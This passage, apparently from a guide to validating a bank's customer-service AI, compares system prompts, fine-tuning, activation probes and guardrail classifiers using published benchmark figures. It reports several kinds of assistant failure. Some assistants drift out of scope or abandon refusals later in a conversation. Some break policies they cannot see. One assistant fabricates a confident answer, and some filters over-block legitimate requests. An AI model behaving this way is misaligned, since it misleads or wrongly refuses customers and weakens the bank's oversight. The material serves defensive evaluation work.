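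The unit in which errors are counted also matters. In a trial of TORTUS, a tool that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, the maker looked for unsupported content that could influence a clinical decision, such as a diagnosis or prescription. Without the tool's main safety check, such content made up 2.9% of the text chunks in real-world notes. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) instead gives the result by note, with out-of-scope performance in about 39% of notes without guardrails and 20% with them. The rate per note can be much higher because a long note has many chunks, any of which can contain an error. The card-dispute limits are per conversation because one wrong sentence in an otherwise accurate chat can lose a customer a refund.

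A limit also depends on volume. If use of the assistant doubles and the bank still sets aside only $9,000, the acceptable rate of false answers falls to 0.5%, even though the software hasn't changed.

Human error rates are a useful comparison for these limits. Clinicians in the MHRA programme said they couldn't guarantee that their own transcription was more than 99% accurate. If the bank's phone staff give a wrong deadline in 3% of calls, an assistant that does so in 1% of conversations is an improvement, and rejecting it for missing a 0.1% limit could leave customers with the worse service.

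### Common faults

Disagreement among testers about what to test is often the first sign that an intended-use statement is too vague. Two testers working from "a customer-service assistant" would write quite different test sets, and both could report good scores without having tested the same thing.

Another fault is to combine several purposes in one intended use. The MHRA gives the example of a triage product that combines separate predictions, such as sepsis and cardiac arrest. The MHRA expects evidence for each prediction. An overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one purpose. Suppose the card-dispute assistant is wrong in 0.4% of conversations where it explains the rules and 6% of those where it opens a dispute. If it opens a dispute in a tenth of conversations, the overall error rate is 0.96%, just under the 1% limit.

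An intended-use statement can also go out of date as developers add features. If the bank lets the assistant order replacement cards, the old tests will still pass because none of them covers replacement cards. A growing share of real requests that resemble nothing in the test set suggests that the statement is out of date. Reviewing each new feature separately may not be enough, since the MHRA found that features that each carry little risk can together change what a product does.

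Sometimes the use statement is clear but the evidence supports a different use. In another MHRA example, a company wants family doctors to use its software to detect gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. Its test images came from specialists at a single hospital, and more than 80% of the patients were women. The company has to run a new study and narrow the age range, which delays approval by two years. A validator can catch such a mismatch early by comparing the test set with the use statement line by line. For the card-dispute assistant, this comparison would quickly show if bank employees had written the test set in tidy English.

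Finally, some statements rely on a disclaimer. TORTUS's statement rules out replacing a clinician's decisions on diagnosis or treatment, but its notes still contained content that could influence those decisions. A tester can test for the same fault in the card-dispute assistant by asking whether to sue a shop. If the assistant recommends suing and adds that this isn't legal advice, it has failed. An automated check for disclaimers, one of the methods Zhou suggests, could still pass the answer.

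## Keeping the model to its task

The use statement for the card-dispute assistant rules out refunds and predictions of who will win. The bank can make refunds impossible by giving the assistant no way to issue them. It can't make predictions impossible in the same way, because a prediction is only text, and a model that can explain a dispute deadline can also guess how the dispute will end. The bank has to rely on instructions, training or filters to control what the assistant writes, and all of these sometimes fail.

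### Limits on tools and data

A language model can't move money or open a file by itself. It writes a request in a set format, known as a tool call, and ordinary software carries out the request or rejects it. If the developers provide functions only for reading card payments, opening a dispute and transferring the customer to staff, a request for a refund does nothing, even if a customer gets the model to write one. The function that reads payments should take the customer's identity from the app's login and ignore any name the model supplies, so that a customer who gets the model to look up a neighbour's account sees only their own. The function that opens a dispute can wait until the customer has pressed a confirmation button.

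A written rule can be mistaken for a permission. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for AI agents, gives an example policy for an email assistant: "This read-only app must not modify or send emails." The policy is part of the text the model reads, so if the app's login still allows sending, the app can send an email whenever the model overlooks the rule. An app whose login allows only reading can't send anything. Documentation might describe both apps as read-only, so a validator should ask which software would stop the email.

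Limits enforced in software are also much easier to test. The validator can skip the chat, use the assistant's own login to request a refund or another customer's records, and see whether the bank's systems reject the request. A fixed rule gives the same result each time, so a handful of attempts per function may be enough, whereas testing an instruction takes hundreds of attempts and only estimates how often the model follows it.

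Software can also check facts that aren't in the model's input. Suppose the bank must not open disputes on accounts under fraud investigation, and the fraud flag sits in a separate database. A prompt can't prevent this, because nothing in the model's input distinguishes the request from a normal one. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on 60 risky cases in which the model lacked the deciding fact. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of them. The researchers withheld the fact deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often such cases arise at work, but it does show that the check belongs in the function that opens disputes.

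These limits take engineering time and block some useful behaviour along with the dangerous kind. For example, a customer with an obvious double charge has to wait for staff to issue the refund. Customers can also still misuse permitted actions, such as by using the assistant to open a dispute they know is false.

### System prompts

A system prompt is the easiest way to restrict what the assistant talks about. Someone can write one in an afternoon, it works with any vendor's model, and the bank can change it the same day. The model processes the prompt again in each conversation, so a long one adds a little cost and delay. Training makes the model likely to follow the prompt but doesn't guarantee that it will.

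In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well such prompts keep a model to its task. They turned each model into 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler, by giving it a different system prompt for each. The prompts set out the assistant's role, what it could and could not do, and a stock reply for out-of-scope requests, along with example answers.

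The researchers gave each assistant 50 questions that three annotators had all agreed were in scope. They also gave it 3,351 plain out-of-scope questions from an existing collection of exam questions on academic subjects, and versions of those questions disguised to look like the assistant's normal business. They ran all the tests in English, Chinese and Hindi.

The score combines the share of in-scope questions that the assistant accepts with the average of its two refusal rates:

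refusal rate = (plain refusal rate + disguised refusal rate) ÷ 2

score = 2 × acceptance rate × refusal rate ÷ (acceptance rate + refusal rate)

In English, the open-weight model Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions. It refused 99.32% of the plain out-of-scope questions and 28.70% of the disguised ones:

refusal rate = (99.32 + 28.70) ÷ 2 = 64.01%

score = 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 ÷ (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77%

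This kind of average, the harmonic mean, is pulled towards the lower figure, so an assistant that refuses everything scores zero. An ordinary average would have given Qwen-3 81.53%.

The closed models, which Lei and colleagues tested in English, varied widely:

| Model | Score | In-scope accepted | Disguised out-of-scope refused | Plain out-of-scope refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45% | 99.81% | 95.24% | 95.14% |
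| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09% | 94.76% | 99.19% | 99.90% |
| GPT-5 | 89.04% | 99.05% | 63.35% | 98.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90% | 96.67% | 37.32% | 98.86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.07% | 64.76% | 92.68% | 97.62% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.05% | 99.90% | 77.96% | 7.90% |

GPT-4o mini and Qwen-3 235B score almost the same but would cause the bank quite different problems. In a month with 90,000 in-scope conversations, GPT-4o mini would turn away about 31,700 legitimate customers, a false-block rate of 35%, while Qwen-3 would turn away about 860. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, report a model's compliance with a company's rulebook as a profile for this reason, because "one number hides how it was earned". The bank should compare each rate with its own limits and ignore the combined score. It might also give the plain questions more weight, since most customers who stray off topic don't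 disguise their questions.

#### Requests close to the business

Forbidden requests that resemble permitted ones are harder to recognise than plainly unrelated ones, such as a physics exam question put to a bank's chatbot. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Compass*, built eight simulated company chatbots with system prompts listing what each company allowed and prohibited. A carmaker's chatbot could discuss safety ratings but not rival brands, and a healthcare chatbot could give clinic locations but not diagnoses. GPT-5 correctly handled 99.8% of straightforward permitted requests, but only 13.0% of straightforward forbidden ones and 3.3% of those designed to obscure the violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly handled 26.9% of the straightforward forbidden requests, and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 22.1%.

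These figures probably overstate the problem. Choi and colleagues counted a response to a forbidden request as correct only if the chatbot explicitly refused and kept to the policy. A chatbot asked to compare two brands might describe its own company's car and leave the rival out. The carmaker may be happy with that answer, but the scoring would count it as a failure. Still, the scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13% here and GPT-5's 98% on plain exam questions. A bank should test its assistant mostly on near misses, such as questions about loans, replacement cards and the customer's chances of winning.

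Many real messages also involve several rules, like the question about getting money back before the rent is due. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, generated requests that required a chatbot to apply more than one company policy in a single response. Across nine models, the error rate was 33.1%.

Results also depend heavily on the foundation model. Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, audited an assistant before its public release. The assistant answers questions from World Bank documents using Apertus, an open-weight Swiss model, and they compared it with GPT-5 in the same set-up. GPT-5 refused 86.5% of 200 trivia questions, while Apertus refused 35.0%. GPT-5 also refused 72.2% of 496 on-topic questions that the documents couldn't answer, compared with 22.6% for Apertus, though these questions are closer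 to a test of unsupported statements than of scope. Both systems wrongly refused under 5% of answerable questions, so GPT-5 was not simply refusing more of everything.

When the auditors asked for the name of a character in a British sitcom, Apertus first responded that the documents didn't mention it, then gave an invented name, saying the character was "definitely" called Martin Plimpington. The answer was both out of scope and false, and it appeared to be backed by an institution's document service.

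#### Changing the prompt

Lei and colleagues strengthened the system prompt by having the software add a short reminder after the user's message, telling the model to go back to the system prompt. In English, this raised the score of Llama-3.3 70B from 53.92% to 94.99%. GPT-5 had less room to improve, and its score rose from 89.04% to 91.89%. Asking the model to reduce the user's request to its simplest form before responding worked slightly better for GPT-5, at 92.17%.

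The reminder can also make a model reject in-scope questions. It cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of them from 96.67% to 56.57%, which lowered the model's score by more than 8 points. Mistral 24B's acceptance fell from 66.57% to 18.57% in Hindi, though it rose in English. A bank that adds a reminder therefore needs to rerun the in-scope questions too, in every language it supports.

Even the general framing of a system prompt can change how often a model refuses requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biology research requests, compared four framings on 36 requests. Refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. The sample is small, and biology requests raise questions of harm more than scope, but a bank takes a risk if it skips testing a prompt edit because the edit seems minor.

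#### Longer conversations

A test made of single messages can miss failures that develop during a conversation. Lei and colleagues tested Llama-3.3 70B as a human-resources assistant. It refused 99.6% of plain out-of-scope questions at first, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one. Mistral 24B's refusal rate barely changed for plain questions but fell from 93% to 29% for disguised ones.

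Some newer models keep to their refusals more reliably. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often an agent that had refused a safety-critical request carried it out later in a long task. This happened after at most 10% of refusals for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but after 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Vendors train general models to refuse dangerous requests but not questions about mortgages, so refusals based on scope may be less stable than these figures suggest. The bank would have to test that itself.

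### Fine-tuning the model to refuse other tasks

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, so that the restriction becomes part of the model. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of fine-tuning with prompting. They used small models from three families (Mistral, Granite and Llama) and ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, summarising news, writing story endings and working out what a simple program would return. They chose some tasks for the model to accept and others for it to refuse, then tested it on kinds of task that were in neither group.

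The comparison covered several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from the correct answer to each accepted request and from "I cannot answer that" for each refused one. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. The Circuit Breakers method changes how the model represents unwanted requests internally, which disrupts its usual way of answering them. The last method, a probe, leaves the model unchanged and trains a small classifier on its internal state.

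Prompting alone did poorly. Mistral 7B refused only 42% of unfamiliar requests when its system prompt permitted six kinds of language task, and 28% when the prompt permitted mathematics and program execution instead. The false-block rates were 10% and 16%, respectively. The prompts contained little more than the names of the permitted tasks and a stock refusal, so some of the failure may have come from the wording. Vendors have since improved how well models follow instructions, as the best results in *OffTopicEval* suggest.

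The finding about training examples is probably less dated. In the test with six permitted language tasks, the refusal examples came only from mathematics and program execution. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused 95% of new requests of those two kinds but only 28% of unfamiliar kinds, fewer than with the prompt alone. It had learned to recognize mathematics, which didn't help it refuse a request for a recipe. In separate experiments, adding more kinds of task to the refusal examples greatly improved supervised fine-tuning and made it the best choice, while Circuit Breakers did relatively better when variety was low. The bank's refusal examples should therefore include recipes, homework, medical questions and, above all, questions about its other products.

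Besides teaching refusal, supervised fine-tuning improved the model's performance on permitted tasks, because the training included correct answers to them. Most of the methods worked with as few as 128 examples. Circuit Breakers was hard to tune, and small changes in the length of training could alter its results a lot.

A bigger drawback is that a fine-tuned model is hard to keep up to date. The bank needs the model's weights or a vendor that offers fine-tuning, and it must repeat the training whenever it moves to a new model. Widening the scope is also slow. If the bank trains the card-dispute assistant to refuse questions about replacement cards and later wants it to answer them, it has to retrain and retest the model, whereas a prompt would need one new line.

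### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a set of numbers called activations. These differ between, say, a question about football and one about invoices, so a classifier can use them to judge whether a request is in scope. Yunis and colleagues trained such a classifier, called a probe. It correctly refused 91% of unfamiliar requests in one test and 93% in the other, but in the first test it also refused 19% of the requests it should have accepted.

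A probe needs examples of out-of-scope requests, and nobody can collect a complete set. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by learning only from in-scope text. The method first passes the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents them as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as company earnings or software updates. The method then keeps the ten strongest features in each layer and counts how often one feature follows another from one layer to the next. A new text gets a high anomaly score if its sequence of features is rare among the in-scope examples.

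This worked well when the out-of-scope text was very different from the permitted text. When online newsgroup posts were permitted and sentences from film reviews were not, a threshold that caught 95% of the review sentences also flagged 7% of the newsgroup text on the model Gemma-2 9B. An existing method, which compares the model with a copy fine-tuned on the permitted domain, flagged only 0.4%.

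The method worked badly on a dataset of short requests to a virtual assistant, where 150 specific kinds of request were permitted. At the same 95% catch rate, it flagged 83% of legitimate requests on Gemma-2 2B and 48% on the 9B model. Shaheen and Mendelson conclude that the features are too coarse to separate such closely related requests. The bank has the same difficulty, because customers use much the same words to dispute a card payment as to order a new card. The experiments cover only these two small models, so a larger model with finer features might do better.

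Some of the errors were reasonable. When business news was the permitted domain, the method accepted articles that were labelled as science and technology but were about technology companies' profits.

Developers can also use activation steering, which changes a model's activations to push it towards refusing. In six tests on small models, it raised Lei and colleagues' score by 3 to 17 points, but they had to search for suitable settings for each model and assistant. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies steering to models that take images as well as text, so an operator can choose which subjects the model refuses. A bank that reaches its model through a vendor's interface usually can't see or change the activations, so for now these methods are mainly for organisations that run open-weight models themselves.

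### A separate classifier

A scope classifier is a guardrail that checks whether each message should go to the assistant. The surrounding software enforces the result, so blocked messages never reach the assistant, but the classifier can misclassify a message. It works with any foundation model, and the bank can replace either one without retraining the other.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. It checks the user's message before the agent receives it and the agent's response before the user sees it. For each agent, the classifier uses plain-language lists of permitted and forbidden intents.

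A language model drafts the permitted list from the agent's code, tools, prompts and product requirements. The classifier then runs in "shadow mode", recording decisions on real traffic without blocking anything, and the team adds legitimate requests missing from the draft. The forbidden list starts with known attacks and, if the agent's owner wants, common off-topic requests. Drafting from code saves time, but an agent may be able to do more than anyone has approved, so a bank would do better to start from its use statement.

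Uber's process for changing a list is close to what a validator would ask for. Someone edits a copy, never the live list, and tests it on clear-cut cases, attacks and real traffic, using different examples from those that prompted the change. If a human reviewer approves the new list, it goes through shadow mode and then a limited rollout. The old version remains available in case the new one performs worse.

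Uber compared four designs for the classifier. One measured how similar a message was to stored examples. It was fast but handled unfamiliar requests poorly, and staff had to maintain examples for every agent. A fine-tuned classifier did well on agents from its training data and worse on new ones. A combination of stored examples and a language model was accurate but required running two systems. Uber chose a language model that reads the lists and outputs "allow" or "block", so that changing an agent's scope only requires editing text.

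Uber chose the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B as a compromise. It approved 99% to 100% of legitimate messages, while the smallest candidate approved only 49% to 67%, depending on the test set. However, it also let through 15% of a set of adversarial messages. A related model let through only 7%, but Uber judged it too slow.

#### What the lists achieved

Uber's main test used 2,000 messages for four invented agents, which handled office documents and email, workplace chat, banking and travel. About half the messages were legitimate, and the rest were either attacks or out of scope. Many of the out-of-scope messages were sensible requests meant for one of the other agents. The miss rate below combines attacks and out-of-scope messages.

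| What the classifier received | Out-of-scope messages caught | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 57.3% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| A permitted list | 83.3% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| A permitted list revised after errors | 93.5% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| A forbidden list only | 14.5% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 96.8% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The forbidden list alone caught 87% of attacks but hardly any out-of-scope requests, because nobody can list everything that isn't an agent's job. Compared with the revised permitted list alone, using both lists correctly blocked 27 more messages but also blocked 46 more legitimate ones. Legitimate messages would make up an even larger share of the additional blocks in real traffic, where they are far more than half of all messages.

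The team had revised the list by studying errors on these same messages, which gave the revised version an advantage. Pal and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise on separate halves of the data. The first version caught 81.5% of out-of-scope messages in one half, and the revised version caught 93.6% in the other, so the improvement looks real. But the same process generated both halves. The labels also follow the permitted list itself, so if the list permits something it shouldn't, the test counts the resulting approval as correct.

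The card-dispute assistant had limits of 10% for out-of-scope answers and 2% for false blocks. On the test figures, a classifier would meet the first limit, missing 6.5% of out-of-scope messages, but exceed the second, with a false-block rate of 3.6%. That rate would send about 3,240 customers a month to phone lines that can take 1,800.

Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% across various agents in production. These rates would satisfy the bank, but Pal and colleagues don't give the counts behind them, and Uber's customers presumably ask different things from the bank's. Uber also rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed a length limit, without classifying them. If many of those are legitimate, Uber is turning away more customers than the false-block rate suggests.

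The checks add little delay. On a single processor, the typical check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and nine in ten took no more than about 61 milliseconds, excluding network time.

#### Where the classifier falls short

Messages that combine permitted and forbidden requests are a problem for any classifier that can only allow or block. Uber's classifier blocked 92.2% of them. That suits an agent whose owner wants to reject anything suspicious, but the card-dispute assistant is supposed to answer the permitted part. The bank could add a third outcome that lets the message through with a note about what to leave out, though the assistant might not follow the note.

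Pal and colleagues also used other AI models to attack the classifier over several turns. The classifier blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable model when the attacker had the exact list of permitted intents, and more than 90% in the other conditions. But depending on the model, the attackers refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks because their vendors had trained them not to, and a determined person would not hold back in this way.

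The classifier also evaluates each message without the rest of the conversation. A customer who has just disputed one payment might ask "what about the other one?", which is in scope, but only the previous message shows that. The current version also doesn't check the tool calls that an agent makes before it responds, so an agent could issue a refund and the classifier could then block the message explaining it. Uber plans to include the earlier messages and to check tool calls.

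## Filtering harmful and rule-breaking outputs

A request can be in scope and still lead to an answer that breaks a rule. A customer might tell the card-dispute assistant that a parcel arrived, then ask for help writing a claim that it didn't. A scope classifier may well pass this request, since the assistant is meant to help with card disputes. The bank needs a second kind of guardrail that checks for forbidden content.

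### From a written policy to a decision

Most of these guardrails are classifiers built on a language model, often a smaller one than the assistant's. The software gives the classifier a written policy and the text to check. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for whether the text breaks the policy, such as the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its reply. The developers choose a threshold, and the software blocks any text that scores above it.

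Suppose the bank tries three thresholds on 200 answers that break its rules and 1,000 acceptable ones. These figures are invented:

| Threshold | Rule-breaking answers missed | Miss rate | Acceptable answers blocked | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 30% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 3% | 80 | 8% |

The scores of acceptable and rule-breaking answers overlap, so a lower threshold catches more of the rule-breaking answers but also blocks more of the acceptable ones. Reducing both errors at once takes a better classifier or a clearer policy. The bank shouldn't read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of a violation until it has checked that about 80% of answers with that score are violations. The threshold may need to change when the classifier is updated.

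The wording of a policy can greatly affect how well a model detects violations. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested how well 23 models could detect when a coding agent's proposed action, such as deleting data, broke any of 23 rules. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, a model called Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of violations. After Beno added examples and counterexamples, it caught 98.2%, and the other 22 models also caught more. False alarms fell too. With the one-sentence definitions, Jev's false alarm rate was only 2.49% per rule, but because it checked every action against all 23 rules, it raised at least one alarm on 30.6% of harmless actions. With the examples and counterexamples, that share fell to 4.8%.

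Beno works for a company that sells this kind of check, and the test cases were synthetic. The two AI models that wrote the examples also labelled the cases, so the examples may fit the labels better than a bank's own would. The advice is still sensible, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) follows the same principle. The classifier's policy lists both the harmful behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to allow, such as journalism and victim support. The bank's policy could pair "helps invent a missing parcel" with "helps describe a parcel that really is missing".

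### Alarms when violations are rare

Suppose the assistant gives 100,000 answers a month and 0.2% of them, or 200, break a rule. With the threshold at 0.5, the guardrail catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

real alarms = 200 × 90% = 180

false alarms = 99,800 × 1% = 998

all alarms = 180 + 998 = 1,178

In actual use, only about 15% of the filter's alarms are correct, compared with about 95% (180 of 190) in the bank's test. The share is lower because only one in 500 answers breaks a rule in actual use, compared with one in six in the test.

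If the software blocks every flagged answer, 998 customers will wrongly get no answer. Their calls could take up more than half of the bank's spare phone capacity of 1,800 calls. If staff review the flagged answers first, at five minutes each, they will need about 98 hours a month.

The filter still lets through 20 rule-breaking answers. The bank assumed that half of such answers cause harm, so it should expect ten harmful events a month, above its limit of one. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would cut harmful events to three but raise false alarms to 7,984. No threshold in the table is good enough, so the bank will need a better classifier or an assistant that produces fewer harmful answers.

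### Where to put the check

Checking the user's question is quick, and the bank doesn't pay for an answer it will throw away, but the guardrail has to predict what the answer would have been. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that this prediction causes much of the over-blocking (the rejection of legitimate exchanges), because models often respond to a risky question with a refusal or a warning. If a customer asks whether they can claim a refund for a parcel that arrived, the assistant should ideally explain that this is fraud, but a filter on questions might prevent that.

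Li and Zhan's guardrail, for models that handle images as well as text, uses the model's activations to predict whether the answer will be harmful. They report that it over-blocks far less than existing guardrails while detecting harmful content about as well.

A filter that checks only the answer can miss a violation that depends on the question. For example, "Yes, that wording should work" can look harmless on its own but break a rule, depending on what the customer asked. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit this gap in an earlier Anthropic system, which checked questions and answers separately. The researchers replaced the separate checks with a single classifier that reads each answer alongside its question while the model is still writing.

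People paid to break the system found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new design's rate was about half the old one's, though it is based on only two cases. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

An action needs a check before it happens, because the bank can correct a bad answer the next day but may not get a payment back. People often do this checking, but not always carefully. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those actions may well be fine, but Anthropic says that people stop paying close attention after approving many requests. It now offers classifiers that can decide for them.

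### Conduct that only one industry forbids

A bank can download a guardrail trained by someone else, but that guardrail may miss content the bank forbids. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this at Bloomberg, which sells financial data and software. They first listed the risks for investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers. Some apply to almost any company, such as offensive language, discrimination, defamation, leaks of personal data and jailbreaks. Others are specific to finance. "Financial services impartiality" covers recommendations to buy or sell and predictions of prices, and "financial services misconduct" covers inside information, market manipulation and coordination between competitors.

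The data came from four events where trained testers tried to make financial question-answering systems break these rules. Of the 10,400 inputs, 5,898 broke a rule, as did 772 of the 7,340 outputs. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should block.

Gehrmann and colleagues ran four open guardrails on this material, first with each developer's default prompt and then with a prompt expanded to cover the financial categories. In the results below, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the guardrail caught (100% minus the miss rate).

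| Guardrail and prompt | Precision, inputs | Recall, inputs | Precision, outputs | Recall, outputs | Ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, default | 95% | 7% | 25% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard, expanded | 97% | 2% | 33% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, default | 91% | 22% | 47% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, expanded | 89% | 23% | 39% | 13% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS, default | 88% | 17% | 32% | 11% | 0.5% |
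| AEGIS, expanded | 88% | 22% | 30% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, default | 92% | 10% | 37% | 2% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma, expanded | 79% | 35% | 18% | 25% | 32.8% |

With default prompts, even the best guardrail missed 78% of the rule-breaking inputs and 88% of the rule-breaking outputs. Precision on inputs was high partly because more than half of the test inputs were violations. The expanded prompt made a big difference only to ShieldGemma. It then flagged 35% of rule-breaking inputs and 33% of ordinary business questions, so its flags were close to useless for telling the two apart.

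The question "Should I buy SPY today?", about a fund that tracks large US companies, got past almost every set-up. General guardrails are trained on content that is harmful whoever writes it, such as threats or instructions for a crime, and this question contains nothing like that. It becomes a problem when a firm with legal duties to its clients answers it. MLCommons, the industry group whose list of hazards Llama Guard 3 follows, accepts financial advice with a disclaimer, but a broker's regulator may not.

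Inside information is even harder to filter, because a sentence about a company's profits can be illegal to pass on until the company publishes the figures. The text is the same before and after publication, so the guardrail would need the publication date.

A general filter can also block outputs the industry needs. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a tool that summarises companies for investors. It may have to answer questions about child labour, a topic that a general policy could prohibit.

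The guardrails did poorly even on subjects they were built for. Llama Guard 3's developers report an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.94 on their own test, but the guardrail scored 0.34 on Bloomberg's inputs about violence, weapons, drugs and similar subjects. A validator therefore has to test the guardrail on the bank's own material and can't rely on a vendor's score.

All four guardrails date from 2023 or 2024, and Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that training on fixed categories made them poor at following new ones. Beno's results suggest that newer models follow written rules much better. But those rules concerned computing operations that the models already knew well, so the results may not hold for securities law.

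### Eighteen guardrails on general harms

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guardrail models on nine categories of general harm, in English and Chinese. Four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, responded to a set of 1,993 prompts. Two of the four had been altered to stop them refusing, so the test had plenty of harmful answers. The guardrails scored an average F1 of 75.75% on the prompts, 70.53% on the final answers and 66.31% on the reasoning. The lower score on the reasoning matters to anyone who shows or stores it, because a model can spell out something dangerous there and then refuse in its final answer.

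PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on prompts, with a miss rate of 9.58% and a false-block rate of 9.11%. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance on final answers, with a miss rate of 10.60% and a false-block rate of 14.76%. At those rates, YuFeng would catch 179 of the bank's 200 rule-breaking answers and wrongly flag about 14,700 others. The number of false flags would probably be lower in practice, because many of the safe answers in the test were responses to harmful prompts, which are harder to judge than an explanation of a dispute deadline. But even a tenth of that false-block rate would mean nearly 1,500 false flags a month.

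Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and other guardrails let through too much, while ShieldGemma blocked far too much. Yet ShieldGemma with its default prompt had flagged none of Bloomberg's 649 ordinary questions. Error rates depend on the policy, threshold and traffic as well as the model, so a rate measured in one setting may be badly wrong in another.

Averages can also hide a specific weakness. Under one type of attack, YuFeng's F1 on final answers fell from 86.11% to 35.16%, and PolyGuard's from 84.15% to 29.89%.

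Wu and colleagues also checked whether guardrails that explain their decisions could point to the offending passage. The explanations shared few words with the passages annotators had marked, with overlap scores below 15%. Paraphrasing may account for some of the mismatch, but staff reviewing 1,178 alarms shouldn't rely on the explanations to find the problem. Three AI models supplied most of the labels by majority vote, so some of the guardrails' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with those labels.

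### Blocking an agent's actions

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du et al., 2026) tested guardrails on actions that break a rule even though the agent is allowed to use the tool. For example, an agent might have permission to transfer money, but only up to $500 at a time. When the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, didn't know the rules, it broke them in 98.5% of the episodes designed to provoke a violation. With the rules in its prompt, it broke them in 14.77% of those episodes and refused 8.79% of legitimate requests.

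The researchers then had a separate guardrail, the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, judge calls proposed by an agent that hadn't seen the rules. It rated each call from level 0 (pass) to level 4 (block), with level 2 meaning that the call needed verification. They compared blocking only level 4 with blocking everything from level 2 up, before and after ten rounds of training on violations and legitimate calls:

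| Guardrail | Levels blocked | Violating episodes let through | Legitimate episodes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4 only | 19.63% | 3.55% |
| Untrained | 2 and above | 3.18% | 14.58% |
| Trained | 4 only | 8.22% | 7.48% |
| Trained | 2 and above | 2.99% | 12.52% |

The test had 535 violating episodes and 535 legitimate ones. For the untrained guardrail, the stricter rule stopped 88 more violations and blocked 59 more legitimate episodes. Most of these extra blocks were correct because half the test episodes were violations. If one real episode in 100 were a violation, the bank would block about 66 more legitimate episodes for each additional violation it stopped. It could instead send level 2 calls to a member of staff, an option that Shang and colleagues didn't test.

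Under the stricter rule, training reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do. But the rules were synthetic, and every violation could be identified from a single call, so the test doesn't measure how the guardrail would handle a customer who splits one large transfer into many small ones.

The bank should still enforce limits in its payment software where it can. The guardrail is more useful for rules that nobody can write as code, such as the ban on helping with a false claim.

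### Anthropic's classifiers and over-blocking

Anthropic runs classifiers on conversations with its Claude models. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23% more computing power.

The version that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 works in two stages. A probe on the model's activations, which needs little computation, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the probe doesn't block anything itself. On real traffic the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found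 a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. Experts had found such a method against an earlier two-stage version, with substantial effort.

At that rate, the bank would have at most 50 false alarms in 100,000 answers instead of 998. The bank shouldn't expect to match this rate, because these classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers ask about. The bank's forbidden answers are also much closer to its permitted ones.

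Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones, and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose this deliberately. It feared that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

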